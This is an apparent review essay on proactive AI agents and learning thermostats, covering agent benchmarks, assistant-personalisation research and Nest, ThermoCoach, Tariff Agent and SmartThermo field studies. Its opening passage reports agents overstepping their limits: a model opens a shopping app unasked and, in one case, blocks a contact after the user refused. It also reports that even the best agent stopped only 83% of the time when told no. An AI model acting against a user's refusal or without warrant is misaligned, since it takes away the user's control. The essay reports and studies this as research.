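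Chen and colleagues sorted Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on the unprompted tasks by hand. Unwarranted interventions made up 60%, failures to act 20%, trouble operating the phone 15%, and acting after a refusal 5%. The model's scores imply about 20 failures, so the 5% is probably a single run.

In one unwarranted intervention, the agent opened a shopping app and started browsing, although nothing in the log or on the screen suggested that the user wanted to buy anything. The refusal case began with the text message "Hi, this is Bob, my new number". The agent asked whether it should act, and the user said no. The agent then marked Bob as spam and blocked the number.

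Agents ignored refusals more often than the 5% suggests, because that figure is a share of one model's failures, not of the refusals it received. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had the best record of stopping when told to, but stopped only 83% of the time. That rate is probably based on few refusals, since a user can refuse only if the agent asks first. Still, an occupant who says no would expect the agent to stop every time.

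Asking was also a weakness on tasks with vague instructions, where two-thirds of Sonnet 4.6's failures came from asking too little before acting. Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions but passed fewer tasks, so an agent must also use the answers well.

An agent in a home faces the same choice between acting, asking and staying silent as one on a phone, so if an agent overrides a refusal on a phone, there is good reason to worry about one that controls the heating. The scores do not carry over, though, and a home would probably be harder. A phone log can record exactly what somebody did, such as turning off the 7:30 alarm, while a motion sensor records only that something moved. The agent may also have to serve four people in a living room, rather than a phone's usual single user. Even with irrelevant entries mixed in, the habits in the phone logs are probably tidier than real ones,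 since a language model wrote them from a profile.

The phone test also provides little evidence of whether corrections last. Each task starts with the phone restored to a saved state, so the test can show whether an agent obeys a refusal at the time, but not whether it asks the same question again the next day.

The phone results date from April 2026, and most of the models tested in the simulated house are newer. Neither test includes the stronger models that have come out since. Qwen3.5-9B is the only model in both tests, so the scores can't show how much agents improved in between.

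### What people counted as an interruption

The *ProAgent* study involved real people, though not in an automated home. Twenty volunteers with an average age of 24 recorded 92 hours of daily life, using glasses or chest cameras and a phone. They marked the periods when they would have welcomed help, then rated the help that several systems generated from such recordings. Of the volunteers, 75% said *ProAgent*'s help was not intrusive and the rest were neutral, while 85% said they would be willing to use it in daily life. These ratings were based on examples, not extended use of the system.

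The participants felt interrupted by help that came too often or had little to do with what they were doing. For example, some of the rival systems reacted to underground advertisements while the wearer was looking at a phone. Participants also often felt interrupted by general questions about whether they needed help, and preferred something they could use at once, such as an arrival time or a discount.

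This seems to conflict with the laboratory studies, in which people wanted the assistant to ask first. But those assistants were about to switch on a television or an air conditioner. A bus time changes nothing in the room and is easy to ignore. A general question like "Do you need help?" also leaves the person to work out what help is on offer, unlike a specific one such as "Shall I lower the blinds?" An ambient system could reasonably give information without asking and still ask before it changes the room.

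To avoid reacting to everything in view, the glasses check whether successive images match, a sign that the wearer is looking at something and not just walking past. They also hold back messages that resemble recent ones. Without these two checks, the number of reminders nearly doubled.

Wearers could also correct the system by talking to it. If somebody said they didn't want bus times at a certain stop, the software stored the comment with the location and applied it only there. This feedback reduced false alarms by 5.8%. A comment tied to a place is more precise than most overrides, which don't show whether the occupant objects to the action itself or only to its place or timing.

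The count of false alarms is uncertain. A participant might not mark a moment as one for help, but then approve of a reminder to stand up once they see it. The reminder would then count as a false alarm by the earlier marking but a success by the later rating.

### Learning from a thousand imaginary people

A new assistant has no information about its user, and its early mistakes may lead the user to turn it off before it has learned much. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these mistakes by training an assistant on simulated people. They took 1,000 personas from a collection based on US census statistics and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. Each simulated person then reacted to suggestions an assistant might make during that week.

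This produced about 100,000 examples, which the researchers used to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The labels covered five kinds of preference: when to interrupt, which goals matter most, how much to do without asking, how to phrase things, and how to adapt to the situation.

The assistant then adapts to its own user without further training. As a language model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers, its internal state. When a user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or gives it a low rating, the software compares the state for that suggestion with the state for the user's comment on what would have been better. The average difference between the two gives a direction, and the software adds it to later calculations:

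adjusted state = original state + sum of (strength × direction)

Each of the five kinds of preference has its own direction. That direction's strength grows with repeated complaints and fades without them, so an old exception does not have to last forever.

An ignored suggestion counts here as a complaint, whereas Nest's software treats silence after a change as approval. The difference makes some sense, because an occupant has to act to accept a suggestion but not to accept a change.

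The main timing measure was how often the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated person found acceptable. The untrained model scored 0.14. The score rose to 0.39 with training only to imitate good responses, to 0.82 with training that used the five labels, and to 0.88 with individual adaptation.

These figures depended heavily on which model simulated the user. The timing score was 0.88 with GPT-4.1, which had also helped to create the training data, but fell to 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 with Llama-3.1-70B. The assistant had apparently learned a good deal about how GPT-4.1 simulates people. Using 1,000 personas instead of 100 did not improve timing.

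In a test with real people, 34 participants compared pairs of responses to illustrated everyday situations and preferred the personalised one 62% of the time. They did not know whose preferences the personalised response was meant to fit, so they were judging whether it seemed generally sensible. In a second test, people gave higher average ratings for trust and satisfaction to an assistant that adapted over ten situations than to one that did not. Xuan and colleagues treat the second result as descriptive because the groups were too small for a reliable comparison.

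### A small model that decides when to act

Another proposal is to have a separate model decide when to act, instead of the language model. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small model that monitors activity on a computer. It links each event to the files, applications and web pages involved, so three edits to one document appear as connected events. It uses these links to calculate a score for whether to offer help and to pick out the items most likely to matter. The language model runs only if the score reaches 0.5.

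The researchers tested the small model with 14 language models. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of suggestions that were acceptable with the share of opportunities the system detected. The small model raised F1 for every language model, by an average of 16.7 points. The share of Qwen3-8B's suggestions that were acceptable rose from 15% to 57%. Each check took about 14 milliseconds on a laptop, so a home could run the small model continuously on its own hardware.

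Selecting which items the language model should attend to contributed more to the gain than timing its suggestions. When Liu and colleagues had the system make a suggestion at every event but left the rest of it unchanged, the average F1 score fell by 3.2 points. When they replaced the selected items with random ones, it fell by 8.6 points.

The small model also did its worst at recognising when not to make a suggestion. For about 14% of the test events, the annotators had rejected every possible suggestion. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.64 at telling these events from the rest and 0.74 at recognising events where help was definitely needed. Both scores were better than those of the language models in the comparison, but 0.64 would still mean many unwanted interruptions.

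A home would also need higher thresholds for riskier actions. A separate model makes these easier to set, because a designer can raise the threshold for one device without retraining the language model. The tests used desktop records and an automated judge, so they do not show that the method would suit a home.

### Simulated occupants and real homes

Simulations let researchers stage a fire or repeat a mistake a thousand times without harming anyone. They are good at exposing errors, such as turning off a stove without checking it first, but much less suited to showing whether people would keep using the agent.

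Xuan and colleagues had their assistant make 500 suggestions to each simulated person and found no clear decline in quality. The simulated people kept summaries of earlier interactions, so their reactions could change to some extent. But each of them received all 500 suggestions, however badly the earlier ones had gone. A real person might have turned the assistant off after the tenth, and it would then have received no more corrections.

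The occupants in *HomeLoop* are even simpler. A simulated cook whose stove shuts off doesn't relight it, complain or unplug the agent, and no task lasts long enough for anyone to change their mind about having an agent. Unchanging occupants probably make the agents look better than they are, as Patel and Chernova's robot tests suggested.

None of these five projects put an agent in charge of a home where people were living. *HomeLoop* describes earlier robots that responded to home sensors in physical test sites, such as by going to someone after a fall alert, but those robots followed fixed rules. Language-model agents can already reach ordinary homes through Google's home platform. What they may do there by default is partly a question of consent. Measuring how well they do it would mean counting the households that switch the agents off as well as the suggestions people accept.

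## Interviews and diaries from homes with a learning thermostat

People who have paid for a learning thermostat can switch it off in annoyance, which simulated occupants never do. The first Nest cost $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) reports on interviews with 23 early owners and users in 19 American households.

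The interviews took place between February and September 2012, nearly all by phone, and lasted 45 minutes on average. Ten households also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when they came and went, what they changed and how they felt about the thermostat. Once a week they sent screenshots of the schedule and the Energy History, a record of when the heating or cooling had run, so the researchers could compare people's accounts with what the thermostat had done. The diaries contain 187 entries, from 4 in one household to 37 in another. Eight of the ten households had owned the Nest for less than three weeks when they started the diary, so the entries mostly cover the period when the software was learning fastest and the owners were most curious.

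The study focuses on two features. Auto-Schedule, the learning feature, took about a week to produce a first schedule and then kept revising it. Auto-Away used a motion sensor in the wall unit and, after about two hours without movement, switched to a temperature the owner had chosen for an empty house.

Most owners were pleased with the thermostat as a whole. One woman had found her previous thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors, even in summer, instead of changing the temperature. With the Nest, she changed it from her phone. Software attached to her old thermostat would have had no adjustments from her to learn from. The owners' complaints were mainly about the two automatic features.

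### The daughter's visit

A software designer in California told the researchers in February 2012 that his Nest worked well, but in August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, and the family had turned the temperature down for her. The software then treated the lower temperature as part of their routine. He told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it."

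He knew why he had turned the thermostat down, but Auto-Schedule learned only from the adjustments. As in the earlier guest calculation, these could not show whether the cause was a visit or a change of taste. Yang and Newman point out that designers could easily have added other evidence, such as who was at home, the humidity or the weather outside. They doubt this would be enough, because some routines are unstable and some events are too rare to form a pattern.

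The rules Google now publishes for its older models give only modest protection against such a mistake. They require two similar changes, which a guest staying Friday and Saturday nights can easily cause, and changes on those two days alter the schedule for all seven. According to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*, these models also keep separate schedules for heating and cooling, and the sensitive first week starts again when someone first switches from one to the other. A guest who arrives just as the family turns on the air conditioning for the year could therefore have an unusually large effect on the cooling schedule. The 2012 software may have followed different rules.

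A member of another household had the opposite complaint, calling the Nest "arrogant" because it did not keep to a temperature set by hand. Someone who chose 75 °F (24 °C) for the evening wanted it to stay there at least for that night, whereas the Californian family wanted their change to last only for the visit. Neither household could use the ring to specify how long a change should last.

### An occupied house treated as empty

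A software developer in Arizona who lived alone was working at home when the house kept getting warmer. At ten past two he checked the thermostat and found it was about 80 °F (27 °C), because Auto-Away had come on while he was there. He set the temperature back to 73 °F and turned Auto-Away off. For the next six hours he walked past the thermostat once an hour, because he was not sure that turning the feature off would solve the problem.

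A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning Auto-Away off, but left it off because he expected it to make the same mistake again.

The thermostat first treated the house as empty while he was at home. His remedy led it to keep treating the house as occupied after everyone had left, when nobody was there to notice the error. A system that learned only from corrections made by people at home would drift towards treating the house as occupied.

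An optometrist in Texas suspected that this had happened to him. In the first weeks, Auto-Away had come on while he and his wife were at home, and they had pressed the thermostat to show that they were there. Later it hardly came on at all, and he thought they might have pressed it too often. Months later he concluded that the thermostat was in a poor place for detecting movement, though either explanation would fit what he had observed.

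Four of the ten diary households wasted energy at some point because Auto-Away did not come on while they were out. One woman found that it had not worked for several days during the hottest week. She stopped relying on it to detect when she was out and set a schedule that prevented cooling during the day.

### Learning that seemed to stop

A software designer in Minnesota adjusted his new Nest constantly for the first week because it was fun. He then looked at the schedule and found it "all over the map". He erased it and started again, this time making no more than three changes a day.

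After nine months he reported a different problem. The thermostat had stopped learning after he deleted all the unnecessary temporary changes it had stored. He had entered everything on the schedule himself. He did not know what had gone wrong and thought it was probably his fault.

At least two explanations would not make it his fault. According to Google's current guidance, Auto-Schedule leaves alone any changes an owner makes to the schedule by hand, so someone who has rewritten the whole week may have left it little to revise. The early software also seems to have adapted poorly after the first few weeks, since Nest Labs made responsiveness in that later period one of the two main aims of its 2014 redesign. Neither explanation is certain for this thermostat, but either would mean he had blamed himself for how the product normally worked.

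Other owners were unsure how to teach the thermostat. One wondered whether changing the temperature every hour would confuse the software, and how it would treat adjustments by several people. Another wrote in his diary that he could not tell whether the thermostat had finished learning. He decided that entering the schedule himself would be easier.

### How many found the learning good enough

Yang and Newman name nine people who found that the Nest remembered their settings "well enough" and eight who found that the learning did not work well. They describe the nine as more than half of the participants, but nine is more than half of only the 17 people they name, and 39% of all 23 participants.

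| View of the learning | People | Of these, working in software, web or interaction design |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | 9 | 4 |
| Did not work well | 8 | 7 |
| Not placed in either group | 6 | 1 |

The six people outside both groups were not necessarily satisfied, since they include the man in Arizona and a marketing consultant who had already abandoned the Nest.

"Well enough" was also a modest standard. Many of the nine had regular schedules or kept consistent temperatures, which made learning easy, and they were willing to correct the schedule by hand when it went wrong. People who actively adjusted the temperature as their circumstances changed, like the Californian father who said "we don't live by the clock", tended to have more trouble.

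Nearly all the dissatisfied people worked in software or design, compared with fewer than half of the satisfied ones. With groups this small, the difference could be chance. Technical owners may also have expected more, or examined the schedule more closely. Still, the problems are unlikely to have come from people being unable to operate a thermostat.

### Editing, rationing and monitoring

Most people who were unhappy with the learned schedule left the learning on and worked around it, as long as it made no drastic changes to what they had set by hand.

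Many participants edited the schedule their thermostat had learned. One man found that his contained far more small temperature changes than he needed, and another deleted such changes so that the temperature would not keep shifting. One diary keeper, who had wondered whether the thermostat had finished learning, received a first schedule after three days and rewrote it three days later.

The designer in Minnesota limited how often he adjusted the thermostat instead. This may produce a tidier schedule, but it also makes it harder to tell what he wants when he leaves the setting alone. If he puts up with a chilly evening to avoid teaching the thermostat the wrong thing, software that treats a lack of adjustments as satisfaction will infer that he likes that temperature.

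Others monitored what the software was doing. A sales manager in Texas saw in the schedule that he had set 75 °F on a Wednesday afternoon and that the learning feature had copied it to the other four weekdays. He checked the schedule occasionally and reversed anything he disliked. A web designer in Michigan noticed in the Energy History that his air conditioning was running for ten or more hours a day. After he raised the setting by one degree, it ran for six or seven. He accepted the loss of comfort because it was his "conscious decision".

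The phone and web controls made adjusting the thermostat much easier, and most people used them often at home. One man kept an iPad beside the bed so that he could turn up the heat if he woke up freezing. When controls are easy to use, leaving the temperature alone is better evidence that occupants are satisfied with it. But easy controls also encourage adjustments for passing discomfort that people wouldn't have got out of bed to make, and Auto-Schedule learned from those too.

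This may explain why people were unsure whether the Nest saved energy. Several had expected it to work out an efficient schedule and complained that it had only memorised their adjustments. The man with the iPad joked that playing with it might have cost him an extra $300. One father set the schedule himself to keep his relatives' choices out of it, a decision that had as much to do with family disagreement as with efficiency.

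### Flagging exceptions

Yang and Newman make three proposals, none of which they tested in this study. The first is "exception flagging", in which the system would still learn from ordinary behaviour, but a user could mark an adjustment that it should not learn from. They prefer this to a training period or regular reviews because they doubt that people would spend that much effort on a thermostat.

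They also doubt that people can always tell at the time that an action is exceptional. Their own cases suggest that it depends on the reason for the adjustment:

| What the owner did | Would he have known that it was an exception? |
|---|---|
| Turned the temperature down for his visiting daughter | Yes |
| Kept changing it in the first week because it was fun | Probably, though he had little reason to mark each change |
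| Woke up freezing and turned up the heat | Perhaps only after seeing whether it happened again |
| Turned it down because Auto-Away had let the house get hot | He knew that something was wrong, but not what |

A flag would therefore have suited the guest case, but it would have been less useful in the last case, where the system needed to learn that somebody was at home. Even a person who recognises an exception has to remember to mark it, and the daughter might have turned the ring without knowing that a flag existed.

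Google has since added a similar feature. *Hold the temperature on your thermostat* explains how owners of the plain Nest Thermostat and the current learning model can make it ignore scheduled and automatic changes until a chosen time. One suggested use is keeping visitors comfortable. A normal hold lasts at most 24 hours, so a week's visit would require at least seven holds. If the app doesn't offer the desired temperature, the owner must first set it as an ordinary change, which the software may learn from. Google's instructions do not explain whether the software also learns from temperatures during a hold. The feature would have helped the person who wanted 75 °F to last all evening, but it may not have kept the daughter's visit from affecting the schedule.

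Earlier learning models lack this feature. In an undated post on Google's forum, *No "hold" function on Nest Learning Thermostat*, EyeDoc123 complained that the Nest couldn't hold the temperature during a holiday week with the family at home, although the cheap thermostat it replaced could. One anonymous complaint doesn't show how common the problem was, but it closely resembles the visit in California.

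Yang and Newman thought that exceptions might be easier to identify afterwards, but did not know when to ask about them. One answer is the current Nest's option to propose changes for approval, which Trinh (2024) announced in *9 new things about the Nest Learning Thermostat* when the thermostat went on sale. A father who received such a proposal during his daughter's visit could reject it before the schedule changed.

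The question comes at a sensible moment, after the software has noticed a pattern and before it acts. But the owner has to choose "Suggestions" over "Automatic", and then has to see the message. If push notifications are off, Google's instructions are to open the app, tap the profile picture and look in an inbox. The owner can accept or reject the suggestion, but has no obvious way to accept it temporarily, such as until Sunday.

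It is unclear how many adjustments now lead to a proposal. According to Google Nest's *An introduction to learning*, the current model learns differently from earlier ones, so the rule about two similar changes may not apply to it.

### Explaining in passing

The second proposal is "incidental intelligibility", which means explaining the system in small pieces while people are using it for something else. Owners mostly wanted to understand how it learned only when something went wrong. A brief explanation while somebody turned the thermostat's ring might prevent a misunderstanding without taking extra time.

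The current Nest shows owners some of what it is learning and doing. When an owner changes the temperature, the thermostat can display a message saying that it is learning from the change. It displays later messages when it has updated a stored temperature, or moved or added a scheduled event. Pressing the display brings up a description of what the thermostat is doing in the background.

Such messages would have helped the diary keeper who could not tell whether the learning had finished. They would have been less helpful at the start of the daughter's visit, since a family may know the thermostat is learning without knowing that it will apply tonight's temperature to all other nights. A more useful message would state the likely consequence and offer to prevent it.

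People may not need much explanation to understand the basic idea of how a learning thermostat works. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) recounts exit interviews with 20 users of SmartThermo, another learning thermostat. Three had never thought about what it was learning. Most appeared to understand it fairly well, but some had a mistaken idea of how it worked, more often with a version that learned indirectly. A rough understanding of how a thermostat learns would not have told the owner in Minnesota why his had stopped, though.

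The number of separate automatic features adds to the confusion. Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule* explains that turning off learning does not stop the thermostat from changing the temperature when it detects that everyone has left, because a different setting controls that. Turning off learning also keeps the existing schedule, and if somebody later turns it on again, the software starts from whatever temperatures are in the schedule then. An owner who turned off learning after the thermostat had already learned a guest's temperatures would therefore have to remove them from the schedule as well.

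### A year later

Yang and Newman's third proposal is "constrained engagement", which means that people should occasionally give a learning system some thoughtful attention, but not so much that dozens of such devices would overwhelm them. In 2013 they thought the Nest mostly achieved this, because its owners enjoyed using it and looking at their energy records.

Their follow-up study, *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014), gives reason to doubt this. It reports on interviews with 15 people from nine of the original households, 12 to 21 months after they had installed the Nest. Many had not checked their schedule or Energy History for at least six months. Only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to save energy. Most simply turned the temperature up or down, as they would with an ordinary thermostat. One man had once treated scheduling almost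 as a game, but the novelty wore off in less than two months.

The researchers asked them to look at their schedules and energy records again. In four of the nine households, people were surprised by what they found:

- The man in Arizona had set the thermostat to "Away" for a weekend, which kept the empty house at 80 °F. On ordinary days his schedule let it warm to 85 °F (29 °C), so going away used more cooling.
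- The optometrist had checked that his thermostat was in "Away" mode after leaving on a Friday, but the air conditioning had come on again during the weekend.
- A couple in California believed that their two Nests were adjusting the temperature to suit them. One of the two had no schedule at all, although its learning feature was on.

Yang and colleagues note that none of these people would have noticed a problem without the interview. The optometrist and both members of the couple were among the nine who had found the learning good enough. Another of the nine had not checked his thermostat for about a year but trusted it, partly because it was "fancy" and lit up when he put his hand near it. Users' satisfaction with a learning thermostat is therefore weak evidence that it has learned anything.

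For comparison, the same paper also draws on diaries kept by 16 users of conventional thermostats. One woman usually turned the heating up from 64 °F to 70 °F (18 °C to 21 °C) when she came home in winter. She once forgot, and noticed only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row. She concluded that people can tolerate a wider range of temperatures than they realise. The fact that she didn't turn up the heating on those evenings showed only that she hadn't noticed the cold.

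Although people had stopped checking and editing, there is little evidence that they had abandoned the thermostat. The marketing consultant is the only participant listed as having done so. However, the follow-up reached fewer than half of the original households, and anyone who had removed the Nest had less reason to take part, so the true abandonment rate could be higher.

Reminding people to check the thermostat might not be enough. One man knew of two changes that would save energy but had forgotten to make them. The optometrist's wife thought she might start checking the thermostat before leaving the house, then quickly admitted that she would not. Yang and colleagues suggest letting schedules expire, or asking owners to choose between the current schedule and a more efficient one. The owner should be able to accept a proposal immediately and see how much it is likely to save. A later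 field trial tested a coaching thermostat built on this idea.

Google has moved in the same direction with its suggestions. *Google Home app will show estimated Nest Thermostat energy savings next month* (Schenck, 2026) reports that savings estimates are due in the app in December 2026. In 2012, owners could judge their savings only from their bills and the Energy History.

### The maker's own test

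Nest Labs tested its 2014 redesign of Auto-Schedule on customers in a six-week summer trial. It told everyone they were receiving the new version but gave half of them the old one. This is a better test than counting overrides in a single group, because both groups had the same time to settle in or lose interest.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature adjustments in six weeks | 33.31 | 30.74 |
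| Average schedule edits in six weeks | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| Preferred the "new" version | 36% | 46% |
| Preferred the previous version | 14% | 16% |
| No preference | 50% | 38% |

The new software reduced adjustments by 8% and schedule edits by 31%. The average owner made one fewer adjustment about every 16 days, which few people would notice. More than a third of those who still had the old software preferred it to what they believed was an earlier version, so much of the apparent enthusiasm for the redesign may have come from hearing that it was new. Nest Labs does not report how many people took part, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the differences are.

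The original Nest started with an empty schedule because the company's first trials had found that people given a ready-made schedule over-adjusted it and wasted more energy than people who began with none. The current model now starts with a schedule instead and adapts it, according to Trinh. It can also use the motion sensor or a phone's location to add energy-saving temperatures to the schedule.

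### Whose homes these were

Yang and Newman's participants were mostly affluent, technically skilled and keen on new devices. The researchers recruited them through email, Facebook and Twitter, and by contacting people who had posted publicly about the Nest, which probably favoured owners with strong opinions. Of the 19 main users, 18 were men. In 15 households the researchers interviewed only the main user, so most of what they learned about wives, children and guests came from the man who had installed the thermostat. They heard about the pregnant daughter, for instance, only from her father.

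The researchers noticed that other household members often used the Nest as they had used the old thermostat. These people were still teaching the software each time they turned the ring, perhaps without knowing it.

Two interview studies from 2026 look at more members of the family, though neither centres on learning thermostats. For *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) visited 21 Taiwanese families for about three hours each and interviewed parents and children separately. The homes had devices such as voice assistants, connected lamps and water heaters. Fathers more often set up the technology, while mothers more often adjusted it as circumstances changed. Scheduling an air conditioner to switch off at two in the morning is efficient, but it doesn't suit a night when a child is still awake.

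*Making Smart Homes Fit for Autistic Children* (2026) found that automation sometimes saved caregivers time but also gave them new work, such as rephrasing a child's request for a voice assistant or correcting an automatic action by hand. The study recommends counting this work, which a tally of successful automatic actions would leave out, when judging how well a system performs.

Both studies raise a problem for exception flagging, which assumes that most behaviour is routine and that exceptions are rare enough to mark one by one. Hong and colleagues argue that changes such as a child lying awake "are what family life is made of", not departures from an ideal household. If so, somebody would have to use the flag constantly, and in many of these families that would probably be the mother, who already readjusts the air conditioning.

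## Field trials and usage records: what happens when people can correct the system

Interviews with people who all own the same thermostat can show why they override it, but not whether another way of sharing control would suit them better. Field trials can test this by giving similar households different designs. Usage records cover far more homes, but they usually contain times and temperatures without the occupants' reasons.

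### Schedules that people could accept or change

After interviewing Nest owners, some of the same researchers studied ThermoCoach, which works out a more efficient thermostat schedule and lets occupants decide whether to use it. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, by Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, describes a 12-week trial in 2014 in homes with Nest thermostats and similar weather. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, with its learning features off. A second used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away. The third also programmed by hand, but in August received an email with ThermoCoach's suggestions.

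For six weeks, ThermoCoach had used motion sensors and Bluetooth tags to estimate how likely each home was to be occupied at each time of day. It kept the household's usual temperatures and added "setbacks", periods when the air conditioning lets the house get warmer to save energy. The email showed the current schedule next to three alternatives:

| Option | Projected saving | Expected comfort |
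|---|---|---|
| High Comfort | 5% | barely changes |
| Energy Saver | 7% | may decrease slightly |
| Super Energy Saver | 10% | will decrease |

Occupants could activate one of these with a click, or edit it first.

The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7% more energy than the group that programmed by hand and 12.4% more than the group that used Nest's learning, so the most automatic design saved the least. But the groups were small. The interviews covered 36 households, 13 of them in the ThermoCoach group, so a few unusual homes could have shifted these percentages considerably.

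The schedule changes are more convincing evidence. Fifteen of the 36 homes started with a single temperature all day. All six of these in the ThermoCoach group added setbacks, while none of the nine in the other groups did. Every household received Nest's monthly energy report, so information about past use was not enough to change those nine schedules.

One man, Jim, had grown up believing that a constant temperature was most efficient, and kept his house at about 76 °F (24 °C). He chose High Comfort, which let the house get 4 °F warmer at one time of day and 8 °F warmer at another, and said he would probably experiment again. Steven, who had a similar belief, accepted Super Energy Saver but edited it to cap the setpoint at 78 °F. An automatic system would probably have imposed the full setback on him, and he might then have switched it off.

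Five of the 13 homes adopted nothing. People who refused or edited the suggestions often knew something that the occupancy sensors could not detect. Laura kept rabbits, and the 87 °F (31 °C) proposed for an empty house was too hot for them. Emma, who was having hot flushes, vetoed a warmer bedroom at night. But one person said she was too busy to set a schedule, and another did not remember receiving the email. A system that counted these last two cases as rejections would mistake a failure to respond for dislike of the suggestions.

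Some mistakes appeared only after people had accepted a schedule. Liz thought hers was working well until the final interview, when she saw that it included a setpoint of 83 °F (28 °C). She then remembered seeing that temperature on the thermostat and repeatedly turning it down, without thinking to check the schedule. She suggested that ThermoCoach should detect repeated overrides and send a new proposal. In another home, a technical error had left the old schedule running, and nobody noticed until the interview.

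Koehler, Ziebart and colleagues (2013) found a similar division between what people and software do well. For three months, they gave ten participants feedback on their heating and remote control of it. The participants controlled it with 78.8% accuracy, 6.3% better than without the system, but still wasted a lot of energy heating homes they had left for the day. Using data from the trial, the researchers developed an algorithm that predicts occupancy from a phone's location and controls the heating with 92.1% accuracy. They recommend combining manual and automatic control. Software can track when everyone is out, but occupants still have to tell it about needs it can't detect, such as those of pet rabbits.

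### Choosing how much to delegate

ThermoCoach always left the decision to the occupants. *Tariff Agent* (Alan, Costanza and colleagues, 2015) tested software that could choose the next day's electricity tariff. People decided how much of that choice to delegate and could change their minds at any time. The tariffs were imaginary, but the researchers measured each home's real consumption, deducted its cost from a budget, and paid participants the remainder in shopping vouchers.

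Ten people took part in the first trial, which lasted 14 days, and 12 in the second, which lasted six weeks. Everyone started on the setting that required the most involvement:

| Setting | What the software did | Autonomy level | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion-only | texted a proposal and switched if the person replied "Yes" | ask first | 5 stayed on it | 8 stayed on it |
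| Semi-autonomous | switched, then sent a text | act and notify | 5 tried it | 4 tried it |
| Fully autonomous | switched without a text about the change | act silently | nobody | nobody |

Most participants in the Taiwanese laboratory study had said that an assistant should act without asking when it was confident. None of these 22 people chose to let the software act silently when their own money was at stake. Greta said she wanted to know if something changed. Louisa, who was very busy, let the software switch her tariff but said the confirmation texts made her feel in control.

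The starting setting may have influenced these choices. People in the first trial had said they would eventually want less frequent reports, so the researchers added that option to the second. All 12 participants left the reports on the daily default. They said the reports were useful, but some may also never have got round to changing the setting. The same could be true of the eight who stayed on suggestion-only, although several of them said they wanted to keep control.

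Counting only replies to the texts also understates how often people agreed. In the second trial, they accepted 38% of the 139 suggestions sent by text. On another 49 occasions, they had already accepted the suggestion on the website, so the software sent no text. Including these raises the acceptance rate to about 54%.

### Why people blamed themselves

In the second trial, Tariff Agent predicted the cheapest tariff correctly 65% of the time. When the researchers asked about its mistakes, participants mostly blamed themselves. Gerard said, "I think it was always my fault." Lucy said the error was hers because she had not told the system about something that would change her consumption.

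If users did not intervene and the tariff was wrong, the mistake could seem to be their own omission. The right tariff depended on how much electricity they would use the next day, and the software forecast the same use as the day before. They could correct this forecast if they planned to do the laundry or go away. They could also see past forecasts and costs on the website, and take back control of the decision whenever they liked.

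People's forecasts may have helped. They entered 110, and 85 of these (77%) led to the correct tariff. But they may have entered forecasts mainly on days that were easy to predict, such as when they were going to be away.

Alan and colleagues conclude that being able to adjust a system's autonomy makes people feel in control, and therefore responsible. They contrast this with earlier research suggesting that people delegate to software partly to shift the blame. They consider their result promising because people who share the blame may keep working with a system instead of abandoning it.

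The trials do not isolate the effect of adjustable autonomy, because every participant had it. As Alan and colleagues acknowledge, people may also have felt responsible because electricity use is a personal matter that software has little information about. Participants may have been more forgiving because a university ran the system, and several said they would not want an energy company to run it.

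A less encouraging interpretation is that people who blamed themselves for not mentioning their visitors were partly excusing a very simple forecast. Several people believed that the software was learning their habits and would become more accurate, but it was only repeating yesterday's figure. A company could benefit by offering a few settings and letting customers blame themselves for its errors. The Minnesotan whose Nest had stopped learning also thought it was probably his fault.

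Correcting the system takes effort, and participants differed in how much they would accept. Stewart thought he would make about as many mistakes as the software, so he didn't think it was worth logging in every day. Gonca once saw a message too late to change the tariff, so she put off her laundry to suit it. Her change of plans would have made the prediction look more accurate. In shared homes, other people could also make a participant's forecast wrong. Alisa's was wrong one day because her flatmates ran several loads of washing.

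### A button for exceptions

An override changes the room now and may also teach the system what to do later. In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) used a thermostat called SmartThermo to test ways of separating these two effects. Its users took part in the exit interviews mentioned above. Thirty British households used it for four weeks in the winter of 2015. The price of heating changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p, and households kept whatever remained of a £100 budget.

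The manual version had four sliders for setting the temperature at different prices. The other two versions learned these temperatures from occupants' adjustments, but responded to them differently:

- With "direct learning", the software treated each press of a button as uncertain evidence about what the person wanted at that price, then set the heating to its revised estimate. It could take several presses to move the setpoint by half a degree.
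- With "indirect learning", the thermostat held the requested temperature for an hour while the software learned from it, then returned to the temperature it had learned for the current price.

All three versions also had a "boost" button, which turned the heating on for an hour. The learning versions ignored boosts when estimating preferences, so a boost served as the kind of exception flag that Yang and Newman had proposed after their interviews.

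These are the averages for each household over the trial:

| | Manual | Direct learning | Indirect learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature changes on the main screen | 36.7 | 13.3 | 18.5 |
| Schedule changes | 18.2 | 47.8 | 21.8 |
| Boosts | 17.5 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| Spent on heating | £55 | £55 | £30 |

Alan and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs, although indirect learning looks cheapest. Each group had only ten homes, and these varied widely. The manual group, for example, averaged 36.7 temperature changes, with a standard deviation of 52.8.

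Households with a learning version pressed the boost button about two to four times a week, often because they felt cold on a particular morning. They didn't need to know anything about how the system learned in order to press it. This is encouraging for exception flagging, since people will use a flag if the same button also gives them what they want.

For the same reason, a boost was not always an exception. One woman with the indirect version said that when the price fell to 5p, she thought, "yes, put the heating on, boost it!" Wanting more heat when it was cheap was the kind of preference the software was supposed to learn, but it did not learn from her request because she had used the boost button. The boost could also only add heat, so it would not have helped someone who wanted a cooler room for a week because of a guest.

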